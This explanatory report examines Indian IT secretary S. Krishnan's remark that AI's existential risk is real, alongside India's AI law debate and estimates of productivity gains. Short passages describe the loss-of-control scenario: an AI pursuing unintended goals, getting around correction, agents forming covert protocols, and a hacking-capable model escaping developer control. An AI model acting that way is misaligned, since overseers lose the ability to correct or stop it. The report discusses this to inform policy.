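# India's IT secretary on AI's existential risk and productivity gains, September 2026

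## The official, his ministry and the terms of the debate

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's information technology ministry, believes artificial intelligence poses a real existential risk but wants India to harness the technology's productivity gains, according to Business Today's *AI’s existential risk is real, but India must harness its productivity gains* (2026), published on 18 September. The remark drew notice because talk of such risks had just gone mainstream, as Kahn (2026) reported that week in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, and because Krishnan had been promoting an Indian AI summit less than a year earlier whose organisers wanted to move away from safety.

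### The secretary and the ministry

Krishnan belongs to the Indian Administrative Service, the corps of generalist officials who run districts, state departments and central ministries. He joined in 1989, in the cadre of the southern state of Tamil Nadu. His official biography, SEMICON India's *S Krishnan*, mostly covers his work in public finance and industrial promotion. He worked on the state budget, was private secretary to the national finance minister (P. Chidambaram, according to Businessworld) from 2004 to 2007, and advised the International Monetary Fund director who represents India and three of its neighbours. He was a senior official in Tamil Nadu's industries department until August 2023 and became secretary of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) on 11 September. He still held the post in December 2026, when IANS's *India must move early on physical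 AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026) reported his call for India to develop its own robotics products instead of supporting other countries' innovations.

Krishnan described the ministry's work to CSIS, a Washington think tank, in December 2025. In the transcript, *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), he said its brief runs from semiconductors and mobile phones to social media regulation, cybersecurity and internet governance, with a division for emerging technologies that handles AI. Telecommunications and broadcasting belong to other departments. Asked whether MeitY was the regulator of AI, the investor or the promoter, Krishnan answered that it was "primarily" a promoter and facilitator, which also did some regulating and some spending.

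The office that would work out limits on AI is also responsible for spreading its use. This makes the September remark less odd than the headline suggests, since both halves of it fall within Krishnan's duties. MeitY also has to weigh limits against adoption internally before any other part of the government sees a proposal. But Krishnan told CSIS that the prime minister's scientific adviser and the departments for science, health, agriculture and education also take part in AI policy, and that the prime minister's office oversees the work directly.

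### Who can commit the government

A secretary in the Indian government is a career official, not a political appointee who sits in the cabinet, as in the United States. The politician above him is the minister, in this case Ashwini Vaishnaw. The President assigns departments to ministers on the prime minister's advice, under allocation rules that the Cabinet Secretariat publishes. Under the Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Transaction of Business) Rules, 1961*, as amended to July 2024, a department conducts all its business on the minister's directions, and the secretary is its administrative head. The civil service's handbook, DARPG's *Central Secretariat Manual of Office Procedure* (2022), makes the secretary the minister's principal adviser on policy and gives the Cabinet responsibility for the government's overall policies.

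A law on AI would have to pass through these hands:

1. MeitY works out the proposal under Vaishnaw's direction and consults the Ministry of Law, whose drafters put government bills into legal form.
2. Every other department with a stake has to agree. If one holds out, the Cabinet decides. This could take a while for AI, which touches most of what a government does.
3. The Cabinet approves the bill. Its standing committees can settle many other matters on its behalf, but the 1961 rules keep legislation out of their reach.
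4. A minister introduces the bill, and both houses of Parliament pass it.
5. The President gives assent.

Krishnan has real influence over the first step but very little formal power after it. The process is shorter, however, where an existing Act lets the government make rules. MeitY can then write new rules after consulting the Ministry of Law, and the 1961 rules do not list this among the cases that must go to the Cabinet. The new rules cannot go beyond what the Act allows. A change in AI policy could therefore come fairly quickly if an existing Act covers it, and slowly otherwise.

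The AI governance groups that Krishnan mentioned in September may be an even smaller matter. A committee of serving officials needs no statute, and the 1961 rules don't require Cabinet approval for one. A new autonomous body would need that approval, as would new posts at the most senior grades.

DARPG allows only ministers, secretaries and specially authorised officers to give information to the press, so Krishnan had the authority to speak publicly about policy. His remarks are decent evidence of what MeitY's officials are working on and what advice the minister is likely to be getting, but they do not bind the minister, the Cabinet or Parliament. Three weeks later, on 8 October, Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reported Vaishnaw as saying that AI must be regulated and that the government would release a consultation paper, a document that sets out policy options and invites comment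 before anyone drafts rules or a bill. Since Vaishnaw directs the ministry's business, his statement was a commitment to hold a consultation, though not to introduce a law.

### What "existential risk" covers

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of drastic and permanent damage to humanity's future. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but if the world recovered, it would not be an existential one, because the damage would not be permanent.

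The argument that AI poses an existential risk usually involves loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The argument is roughly that developers build systems that act increasingly independently, and one of these systems ends up pursuing something its makers did not intend. It is capable enough to get around attempts to correct it, and it does harm on a scale that nobody can reverse. Many people accept the early steps but doubt the last. Loss of control and existential catastrophe can also occur separately. A company could lose control of one system for an afternoon with no lasting harm, and people could cause an existential catastrophe with an AI that obeyed them perfectly, for instance by using it to design a pathogen.

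The worry is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model from 2024 is therefore an ordinary one by 2026. The term excludes most of the AI that Indian officials like to talk about. For example, software that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis, which Krishnan (2025) mentions in *Shri Abhay Tripathi Memorial Lecture*, is not a frontier model, however well it works.

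Governments took up the subject together in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, the first in a series of AI summits. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described how the summits' focus then drifted from the existential risks of frontier systems, through broader agendas in Seoul and Paris, to the "real-world impact" of AI in New Delhi in February 2026. India intended this change, and Krishnan told CSIS two months before the New Delhi summit that the organisers had tried to move away from "the emphasis on safety and other issues" and towards what AI could do for human development.

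Indian officials talk about the dangers of AI, but they often group several together. In the 2025 lecture, Krishnan discussed data privacy, copyright, misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) in a single passage. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, listed cyber threats and deepfakes together as reasons India might need a separate law. In October, Business Today reported that Vaishnaw spoke about safety and training workers in the same address.

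None of these is an existential risk. Job losses can ruin people, but they spread over years, and governments have familiar if imperfect tools such as retraining and income support. A deepfake deceives or humiliates particular people, and a platform can take it down. A cyberattack may disable a hospital's systems for a week before engineers restore them. Governments have good reason to put these harms first because they are already happening, but dealing with them will not necessarily deal with loss of control. For example, a rule that makes platforms label fake videos does not establish whether a model can be shut down.

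Cyberattacks make criminal misuse of AI and loss of control over it harder to separate. A model that can break into computer systems unaided is useful to criminals now, and the same ability would help it escape its developers' control later. A government that tested for one risk would learn something about the other. Even so, when an Indian official promises "AI safety", it is worth asking which risk the official means.

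### The laws already in force

Krishnan's position in late 2025 was that existing statutes could handle much of what worried people about AI. Three matter most.

The Information Technology Act 2000 is the general law of India's digital economy. It gives legal recognition to electronic records and digital signatures, and criminalises hacking and related acts. It also shields intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's content, from liability for that content if they meet certain conditions.

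The intermediary rules of 2021, which MeitY made under the 2000 Act by the shorter route described above, set out many of those conditions. The rules require platforms to handle users' complaints and to remove unlawful material when a court or the government orders it, with heavier duties for the largest social media companies. When Krishnan told CSIS that India could already deal "fairly effectively" with deepfakes, he was referring to the 2000 Act and the rules under it. It is less clear how well they fit chatbots, which compose answers rather than just carrying what someone else has written.

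The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 governs how organisations collect and use people's personal data. Krishnan said in December 2025 that the government had just issued the detailed rules and that they would take effect in stages over 18 months, so some were not yet in force when he spoke in September 2026. The Act covers AI developers that process personal data, but it exempts data that people have themselves made public, which is part of what developers use to train their models.

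These laws deal with content, platforms, computer crime and personal data, and were not written with frontier models in mind. None requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report losing control of it, or show that it can be stopped, so a company could comply with all three laws and still release a model that its own engineers considered unsafe.

### A large user of other countries' models

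India is among the world's biggest users of AI and a major exporter of IT services, but it does not make the leading models. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Krishnan for CSIS, said India had the second-most ChatGPT users of any country, when the service had more than 800 million weekly users. Analysts told the Singapore broadcaster CNA, for *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), that India was not yet advancing the state of the art in AI, and that wider adoption and its consequences were the more immediate concern.

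The government's main response is the IndiaAI Mission, which MeitY has run since 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. It has seven parts: computing power, Indian models, public datasets, applications, skills, support for start-ups, and "safe and trusted AI".

The other parts depend on computing power. MeitY considered paying part of the cost of new data centres but decided against it. Instead, private operators supply capacity at an agreed price, and the government subsidises the researchers, students and start-ups who use it. By July 2025, according to Krishnan, this had produced a pool of more than 34,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. That is a lot of hardware for public use, and IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) described the public computing stock as still growing in July 2026.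 The pool is meant to serve many users at once rather than to help a single company train one enormous model.

Krishnan has given mixed signals about Indian AI models. In the 2025 lecture, he described government-backed teams whose models were not meant to compete with ChatGPT or Gemini, but to adapt AI to Indian languages, law and social conditions. Yet in *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*, he told Choudhury and Tripathi that an Indian foundational model must compete globally to succeed. Perhaps he meant that a local model still has to win over users who can use ChatGPT for free. The safety part of the mission, which he called non-negotiable in the lecture, includes methods for evaluating models, watermarks for AI-generated content and disclosure when AI has assisted a decision. Of these, only the evaluations would bear much on frontier risk.

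Dependence on foreign models has already caused some anxiety among Indian officials. In June 2026, after restrictions involving the American developer Anthropic, they said the US government had promised them continued access to AI, according to *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’* (Seth, 2026). A month later, Krishnan told an Indian broadcaster that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to certain frontier models. India can set conditions on how companies offer such models to its people, and the size of its market would give companies a strong reason to comply. It has much less influence over how developers in other countries train and test the models, and most of the work on loss of control has to happen during training and testing.

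## From existing law to a possible AI law, 2023 to July 2026

In April 2023, Ashwini Vaishnaw told the lower house of Parliament in writing that the government did not intend to regulate AI, according to Editorji's *Indian Government prioritises responsible AI practices over regulation*. By July 2026, he and Krishnan were both talking about a new law. The shift was uneven, and for about two weeks in 2024 the government demanded something close to a licence for new AI models.

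### Early swings

MeitY made the demand in an advisory, a letter telling companies how the ministry expects them to behave. The advisory required platforms to seek government approval before releasing untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users, according to a later report by Storyboard18, a media and marketing news site. It was doubtful whether MeitY could enforce this requirement, and the ministry dropped it in a revised advisory on 15 March 2024.

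Krishnan had been secretary for six months by then. He said afterwards, still well before 2026, that the March guidelines had dealt with some of the concerns and that the government might introduce stronger legislation if necessary, but only after long consultation.

A slower process had begun in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee of the group wrote a draft report on governing AI, which MeitY published in January 2025 and which drew more than 2,500 submissions. The draft favoured self-regulation, according to BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India's AI Governance Guidelines*. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee to review the responses and write the final version. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, led the committee, and its members included ministry officials, a commercial lawyer and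 fellows of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The committee produced the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which MeitY released in November with a foreword by Krishnan.

### The Guidelines of November 2025

The Guidelines are not binding. The committee built them on seven principles, or "sutras", which it adapted from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank:

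1. Trust is the foundation. Without it, people will not adopt AI widely enough to benefit.
2. People first. Humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible.
3. Innovation over restraint. Other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
4. Fairness and equity. Developers should test for discrimination, especially against marginalised communities.
5. Accountability. Responsibility should depend on what a company does, how risky it is and how much care the company took.
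6. Understandable by design. Users and regulators should get explanations of how a system works, where this is technically feasible.
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability. Systems should detect anomalies, give early warning of harm and use resources efficiently.

The third principle attracts the most attention, but it is weaker than its title suggests. It applies only when other things are equal, which they are not when a model might be dangerous. The committee also did not rank the principles, so officials could cite the second and seventh to justify holding back a model, or the third to justify releasing it.

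The practical instructions lean more clearly towards release. The committee advised regulators to prioritise real and present harms and to avoid approvals and licences unless they were necessary, which was very different from the advisory of early 2024. It also recommended that India regulate the applications of AI through each sector's regulator, rather than regulate the underlying technology. This works well for most AI, because the central bank can recognise a bad lending decision and a medical regulator can recognise a missed tumour, whichever model is involved.

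Regulation by sector works less well for frontier models. A model may be able to design a pathogen or break into a power company before anybody has built an application with it, so no sector's regulator would have reason to examine it. The committee also wanted India to develop its own system for classifying risks, based on empirical evidence of harm. Such evidence is useful for setting priorities among scams, biased hiring tools and deepfakes, but for an existential catastrophe it would arrive too late.

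The proposed national database of AI incidents could have helped with this, since minor losses of control may precede major ones. The committee wanted organisations to report incidents voluntarily and in confidence, without fear of penalties. But the Guidelines contain two definitions of an incident. The main text uses one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which an incident has to lead to a specific harm. The glossary's definition also covers unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. If a developer briefly lost control of a model and nobody was harmed, that would count as an incident under the glossary's definition but probably not under the main text's.

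### Loss of control in the Guidelines

The committee named six categories of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. In a short passage on loss of control, it wrote that AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict, so people should be able to review and override their outputs at critical decision points. Where machines act too fast for people to intervene, as in high-speed share trading, the committee suggested circuit breakers and other automatic limits. It also suggested regular testing, audit trails and reporting, especially in critical sectors.

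These are sensible precautions for a bank or an electricity grid, but they assume that the operator can still switch the system off. The committee did not discuss a system capable enough to get around such checks. It came closest in a passage on autonomous AI agents, where it warned that advanced systems might create covert protocols or collaborate in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control". Its concern there was disruption to public order and safety. Krishnan therefore went further than the Guidelines when he called existential risk real in September 2026, though the Guidelines, which he had put his name to ten months earlier, did take loss of control seriously.

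The government's summary made the Guidelines sound stricter than they were. In December, the government's press office stated that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). But the Guidelines were not binding, so any restriction would have to come from a sector's regulator, using powers it already had.

### Why the committee preferred existing law

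The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks. Its main reason was that much of the harm people worried about was already illegal. In an annex, it paired seven harms with the statutes that cover them. For example, the criminal code and the Information Technology Act cover impersonation by deepfake, consumer law covers false claims about an AI product, and disability law is among the statutes that cover biased hiring. The annex is only illustrative, but it leaves out loss of control, which the committee had listed among the main risks. The argument for relying on existing law is strongest where a person does something recognisably wrong with AI, and the committee hardly tested it on other cases.

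Directions issued in 2022 by CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, already require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. If an AI system broke into an Indian network without anyone instructing it to, the break-in would presumably count as a reportable incident. It would be much harder to apply the directions to a developer that lost control of a model inside its own laboratory abroad.

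The committee also worried about burdening a young industry. It thought voluntary measures could respond faster than law and supply evidence for binding rules later. This argument is reasonable if companies take part and someone collects the evidence. To encourage participation, the committee proposed government endorsements, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products with some legal protection.

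The committee did find gaps in the law. The most important was in the Information Technology Act, whose definition of an intermediary is broad enough to include cyber cafes but fits generative AI badly. The Act protects companies from liability only if they do not modify the content they carry, so the committee thought this protection would probably not apply to many AI systems. It wanted Parliament to amend the Act to make clear how AI companies are classified and what their obligations are. It also wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because someone could use an AI system that reads scans to identify the sex of a foetus.

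The *India AI Governance Guidelines* include an action plan with steps to study gaps in the law in the short term, amend existing laws in the medium term, and adopt new laws for emerging risks in the long term. The committee gave no dates, but few readers in November 2025 would have expected the ministry to be discussing new laws by July 2026.

At the launch, Krishnan stressed the use of existing laws, and he told CSIS in December 2025 that new rules were not urgent.

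### The February 2026 rules on synthetic content

Two months later the government tightened its control of deepfakes under existing law by amending the intermediary rules of 2021. According to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), the amendments define "synthetically generated information" as AI-created or AI-altered content that appears real or authentic. They exclude routine editing, changes that make content more accessible, and good-faith educational or design work.

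Under the best-known provision, platforms such as X and Instagram must remove unlawful synthetic content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. The government later proposed that a label identifying a synthetic video stay visible for the video's whole duration.

The three-hour takedown deadline may make a real difference to the victim of a faked intimate video, which can spread widely in a day. It also gives a platform very little time to question a doubtful order, so a cautious company will probably remove the content before disputing the order. The amendments supported the ministry's position at the time on whether India needed an AI law, because MeitY had written a binding rule against a specific harm without a bill or a parliamentary timetable. But MeitY could not use the takedown rule against a model that was dangerous because of its capabilities, such as finding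 weaknesses in a bank's software.

### The bodies the committee proposed

The committee wanted three bodies to coordinate policy. The first was the AI Governance Group, a small, permanent group of senior officials under the Principal Scientific Adviser. Its members would come from five ministries and departments and from several regulators. It would align policy across the government, issue guidelines on complying with existing law, and study emerging risks and whether the law needed amending.

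The committee suggested that a Technology and Policy Expert Committee advise the group. The experts would include people who knew machine learning, law, public administration and national security, and they would brief the officials on new AI capabilities, regulatory gaps and developments abroad.

The AI Safety Institute already existed as part of the IndiaAI Mission. The committee wanted it to test AI systems, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the international network of such institutes. The committee asked the government to give the institute adequate resources but did not suggest a figure.

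Suppose the institute tested a new frontier model and found that it could disable a power grid. The warning would travel as follows:

1. The institute sends a risk assessment to the expert committee and the governance group.
2. The expert committee explains the technical findings to the group.
3. The group issues guidelines, or recommends that a ministry or regulator act.
4. A regulator with legal power over the sector, in this case electricity, imposes requirements on the companies it supervises.

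Only the fourth step can compel anybody, and it applies to the power companies, not the model's developer. The committee did not propose giving any of the three bodies the power to demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a release. The institute therefore could not test a foreign developer's model without the developer's consent. MeitY, the ministry responsible for AI overall, might be able to do more under the Information Technology Act, but the committee had just explained how poorly that Act fits AI developers.

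### The body that MeitY set up

Little of this had been carried out by mid-February 2026. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary for the New Delhi summit, still listed the governance group and the expert committee among the recommendations.

Two months later MeitY created both. Its order of 13 April, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), established a ten-member group under a slightly longer name. The government announced it three days later as the "apex inter-ministerial body" for AI governance, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described it as the first formal body of its kind in India. When Business Today reported in September that governance groups were under consideration,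 one had existed on paper for five months.

MeitY changed more than the name:

| | Committee's proposal, November 2025 | MeitY's order, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister of Electronics and IT |
| Ministries and departments | MeitY, home affairs, external affairs, science, telecommunications | MeitY, economic affairs, science, telecommunications |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition, data protection, banking, securities and others | None |
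| Other members | NITI Aayog, the Scientific Adviser's office | Junior IT minister, Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser, head of NITI Aayog, a National Security Council Secretariat representative |
| Tasks | Policy coordination, guidelines, risks and gaps in the law | The same, plus planning AI deployment and its effects on jobs |
| Power to penalise companies | None | None |

The extra economic work fairly clearly comes from recommendations in the Guidelines and the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, a page on a government information portal, links the group to both. The group has to draw up a ten-year plan for deploying AI, assess the effects on workers in advance, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The sorting depends on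 whether India has the data, skills, laws and capacity for labour adjustment that a use requires. Danger is not a separate criterion, even for deferring a use, though it might be considered when assessing the state of the law.

The chair is now a minister, which gives the group more political weight than a scientific adviser could. However, the minister's department promotes AI, and the regulators who would have to enforce any policy have no seat. Krishnan convenes the group and also chairs its expert committee under a second order of the same date, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), so he has a large say in both the advice and what happens to it. The committee includes Ravindran, another engineering professor, and representatives of three industry bodies covering software, data security and hardware.

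It is much less clear what the group has done. MeitY's order sets no timetable for meetings, and there seems to be no public report that the group met before September 2026, though it may have met in private, as committees of officials often do. On 29 April, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the group was set to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of large language models and chatbots. A month earlier, according to the Parliament of India, a parliamentary committee had presented a report on AI's impact and regulation. The idea of a law was evidently being discussed in New Delhi by the spring, before either Vaishnaw or Krishnan argued for one in public.

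### Washington restricts access

In June the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals from using two newly launched models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (ANI, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). Governments have long used export controls on physical goods such as chips, which keep working after export. But customers use a frontier model over the internet, on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can cut them off overnight.

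This was awkward for a government that was encouraging hospitals, schools and its own departments to use AI. Later that month, Krishnan was in Washington for a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI. He said India had asked what concerned the Americans and how the US could be a reliable supplier. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he told reporters. He left with the understanding that access would not be an issue for "trusted partners".

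The assurance was useful but limited. ANI's account of it comes from Krishnan and quotes no American official. The United States presumably decides who counts as a trusted partner, and could change its decision. Krishnan seems to have recognised this risk, and by 13 July he was saying that India had "no other option" but to build its own capacity in models, data and computing, according to The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026).

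### Vaishnaw and Krishnan raise a new law

Vaishnaw spoke first, in a June interview with the news agency PTI, which The Pioneer summarised. He said that the current information technology law long predated the rapid emergence of AI and that India might need a new legal framework. He added that the government was talking to the industry and would look for a balance between innovation and regulation. His wording was cautious, but in 2023 he had told Parliament that no regulation was planned.

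Krishnan went a little further on 3 July, at a Confederation of Indian Industry cybersecurity event in Delhi. He said MeitY had so far used the IT rules and other existing law to deal with AI, but "now, probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He presented this as consistent with earlier policy, since he and Vaishnaw had always said they would consider regulation when the time was right. That is largely fair, because the Guidelines ruled out a law only "at this stage", and Krishnan had mentioned stronger legislation after the 2024 advisory. But his judgement of the timing had changed considerably since December.

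Krishnan's officials could draft a law, but he would not comment on when one might appear. At the same event, Kumar reported, he said the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores after people misused them to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. Viral videos had shown people using one of the apps to stop electric rickshaws. The case has little to do with AI, but it shows the kind of security threat he was dealing with that week.

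On 19 July he said India needed "a well-calibrated set of rules", according to IANS, with safeguards that AI platforms must follow but that would not stifle innovation. He said the law would have to keep pace with the technology and would take time to design, and that India had discussed what regulation could look like with the European Union and Pax Silica.

According to IANS, the government did not want to copy either the EU's comprehensive AI Act or the lighter approach the United States first took. IANS also reported that policymakers were working on a framework to address the risks of frontier models while leaving start-ups and researchers room to work. This would be a considerable change from the Guidelines, which favour regulating applications. But this is the agency's summary, and Krishnan's quoted words are vaguer. "AI platforms" could mean the companies that train frontier models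 or any service that offers a chatbot to Indians.

### What changed the government's mind

Both men's reasons were mostly about the limits of existing law. Vaishnaw pointed to the statute's age. Krishnan said the law had coped with the first problems, such as deepfakes and labour-related issues, but new threats might require more. Cybersecurity was the threat he discussed most that month. On 13 July he said AI allowed attackers to mount more sophisticated attacks but also helped defenders respond faster. According to the threat report on banking and payments that he released that day, six of the seven predictions in the previous year's edition had already come true on a large scale. This is good evidence that risks were developing quickly, but it concerns crime and does not show that India needed a separate AI law to deal with it.

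Krishnan also cited the American restrictions as a sign of how far opinion on regulation had moved. The restrictions made an Indian law easier to defend, since critics could no longer accuse India of being stricter than the US government. He did not say that they had caused India to want a law.

The American directive in June cannot have started the idea of an Indian legal framework, because Aryan reported the plan in April. An Indian law would also do nothing to stop an American cutoff, and the remedies Krishnan proposed for that problem, assurances and domestic capacity, make sense without any regulation. The directive may well have brought the discussion forward by showing ministers how seriously another government took these models, but this is only an inference from the dates. Vaishnaw's interview came in the same month as the directive, and Krishnan's remark came eight days after he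 spoke in Washington.

The statements of June and July may also have resulted from the government's own process. The Guidelines had called for a study of gaps in the law, and the new group's tasks included one. Officials may have carried it out that spring and found that amendments would not be enough. But neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan cited such a study in the reported remarks. Neither cited a new assessment of risk either, though the committee's "at this stage" had depended on the assessment of risk.

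Neither of them gave existential risk as a reason either. A bill based on the reasons they did give would probably update the definitions in the Information Technology Act, set duties for AI services and strengthen protection against cyberattacks. It could do this without requiring any developer to show that it can control a frontier model.

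## The productivity case, 2025 to mid-2026

In September 2026 Krishnan said that India must harness AI's productivity gains, Business Today reported, repeating a case he had made for more than a year and a half. In February 2025 he told Thakur and Singh roughly what their headline says, *AI will Replace Certain Jobs but Also Create New Ones* (2025). In October 2025 he linked AI to India's ambition to become a developed nation, according to Digital India's *India Must Harness AI as a Force for Social Good* (2025).

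He gave fuller reasons on 18 December 2025, when he told a conference of the business federation FICCI that earlier industrial revolutions had mostly automated manual work, whereas AI was replacing cognitive work such as writing, analysis and programming. People who do cognitive work were therefore at the greatest risk, according to Outlook Business' *AI poses highest risk to white-collar jobs, focus must be on upskilling*. He expected the new jobs to outweigh the lost ones, but mostly through retraining.

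A week later he explained why he was not very worried about India. White-collar jobs make up a much smaller share of employment there than in the West, he said in Bizz Buzz's *India at lower risk of AI-led job disruptions* (2025), and many of them are in science and engineering. He thought Indians would find work developing and deploying AI applications, which takes many trained people, whereas building the models takes small, highly skilled teams. At an event held by the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, he also said that India had much more room than other countries to raise productivity with AI, according to TelecomLive's *Headroom for AI-led productivity boost high in India*.

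In 2026 he talked more about where the gains would come from. In May he cited financial inclusion, health care, education and manufacturing, among others, according to IANS's *AI can boost productivity, governance, financial inclusion in India* (2026). On 5 June he added agriculture and told the technology industry that it had no reason to fear AI. He said the money would come once companies had deployed applications across these sectors, Outlook Business reported.

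Krishnan's doubts about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have held up poorly. In February 2026 he said in The Hindu's *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance* (2026) that their practical use was uncertain and the vision behind them "still far off". But according to The Star's *Code red for India’s coders* (2026), a start-up near Delhi had been selling voice agents since the previous summer that took job applicants through almost every stage of hiring, from screening to orientation. Krishnan expects new jobs to come from people deploying AI, but the more of that work agents can do, the fewer of those jobs there will be.

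### A simple estimate of the gain

Economists often make a first estimate of what AI could add to an economy by multiplying three numbers:

**productivity gain = share of GDP in tasks AI can do × share of those tasks where it is adopted × average cost saving**

If a task accounts for 1% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the country can produce the same output with about 0.1% fewer resources. The formula adds up these savings across all the tasks where people use AI. Each saving must be net of what the AI costs and the time people spend checking its work.

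Suppose, for illustration, that AI can do tasks worth 20% of GDP, that firms adopt it for half of them, and that it cuts the cost of those tasks by a quarter. The gain is a one-time rise in output of 20% × 50% × 25% = 2.5%. Spread over ten years, it adds about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth.

The formula leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could make the true gain much larger. It also assumes that the people whose time AI saves do equally valuable work with it. If they produce half as much in their next jobs, the 2.5% gain falls to 1.25%. If they find no work, the country produces what it did before with fewer people employed, and the gain goes to their former employers or to customers.

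### The estimate with Indian figures

Indian data offer only rough stand-ins for the three inputs. For the first, *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used the government's labour force survey. In 2025, 56.2% of Indians aged 15 to 59 had work, and 6.7% worked outside farming as managers, professionals or technicians. These high-skill jobs make up about 12% of all jobs and are broadly the ones whose tasks overlap most with what AI can do.

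Governance Now's *AI@Work* (2026) cites an index from the software industry body NASSCOM that puts the share of enterprises actively using AI at 87%. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) gives a productivity improvement of 10–20% in software development, so 15% is a reasonable midpoint for the cost saving.

| | Share of economy | Adoption | Saving | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
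| Illustration above | 20% | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Indian stand-ins | 12% | 87% | 15% | 1.6% |
| High-skill workers assumed to earn twice as much as others | 21% | 87% | 15% | 2.7% |
| The same, with adoption assumed to be 30% | 21% | 30% | 15% | 0.9% |

The 12% is a share of workers, but the formula uses a share of GDP. High-skill workers earn more, so their share of GDP is larger than their share of the workforce. The median professional made ₹929 a day in 2025, after adjusting for inflation, compared with ₹328 for service and sales workers. The third row adjusts for this by assuming a ratio of two to one. But AI cannot do everything in a manager's or a doctor's job, so 21% could still be too high.

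The adoption figure is the weakest of the three because it counts enterprises, and a company can count as a user when just one department has a chatbot. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, the AI chapter of the finance ministry's Economic Survey 2025-26, cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 firms worldwide in which 88% used AI in at least one part of the business. Only 7% of those users had fully deployed it across the organisation. The fourth row may therefore be closer to India's position in 2026 than the second or third, although adoption will presumably keep rising.

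The government's estimate is much higher. *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), which the think tank NITI Aayog prepared with McKinsey, projects that India's GDP would reach $6.6 trillion in 2035 at the current growth rate of 5.7% a year, and $8.3 trillion at the government's target of 8%. NITI Aayog's analysts think AI adoption across industries could close 30–35% of the gap between those figures, or $500–600 billion according to Outlook Business' *Increased adoption of AI can add USD 500-600 billion to GDP*. That is about 8–9% of GDP on the current path, three times the highest figure in the table. The analysts expect further gains from research and technology services.

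For the formula to produce a gain that size, AI would have to do tasks worth about half of GDP, with adoption in two thirds of them and a saving of a quarter. NITI Aayog does envisage uses this broad. Its priority industries, which include manufacturing and finance, account for about 25% of projected GDP in 2035, and it suggests extending the analysis to construction, trade and professional services, which account for another 25%. But to produce the gain, AI would have to improve nearly all the work in factories and on building sites, including work that isn't done at a desk.

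### Farms, clinics and small firms

Krishnan's two claims about India, that it faces less disruption from AI and has more room for productivity gains, are in tension. As he said, a small white-collar workforce limits how many jobs AI can replace. By the same formula, it also limits the gain, because AI can only cut the cost of work it can do. Both claims can hold only if AI raises the output of people whose jobs it cannot take over.

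This is possible, and health care is probably the best example. A chatbot cannot examine a patient in a village, but a cheap screening device might let a nurse there detect a cancer that previously only a specialist could detect. Nobody loses a job if the village had no specialist. Countries with few doctors per patient have more to gain from this than countries with many, which is a decent argument for the headroom Krishnan describes.

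The finance ministry's economists collected examples of AI in use in the Economic Survey 2025-26. Clinics in southern India use AI with thermal imaging to screen for breast cancer, and health workers in the east use portable devices to look for oral cancer. Agricultural networks that use AI have improved market access, prices and logistics for 1.8 million farmers in 12 states. A pilot in Pimpri-Chinchwad, a city in western India, uses AI to monitor learning in 18 classrooms across three schools. The economists reported that students there were more engaged and teachers more focused.

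These examples show that people are using AI outside offices, but they provide little evidence about output. The survey reports how many farmers the networks reach, not how much more the farmers grew or earned. Better price information may also move income from traders to farmers without adding to the harvest. That would be welcome but would not raise productivity much. On Ahmed and colleagues' figures, 1.8 million farmers are about 1% of the roughly 190 million working-age people in agriculture. Eighteen classrooms are too few to support a national estimate.

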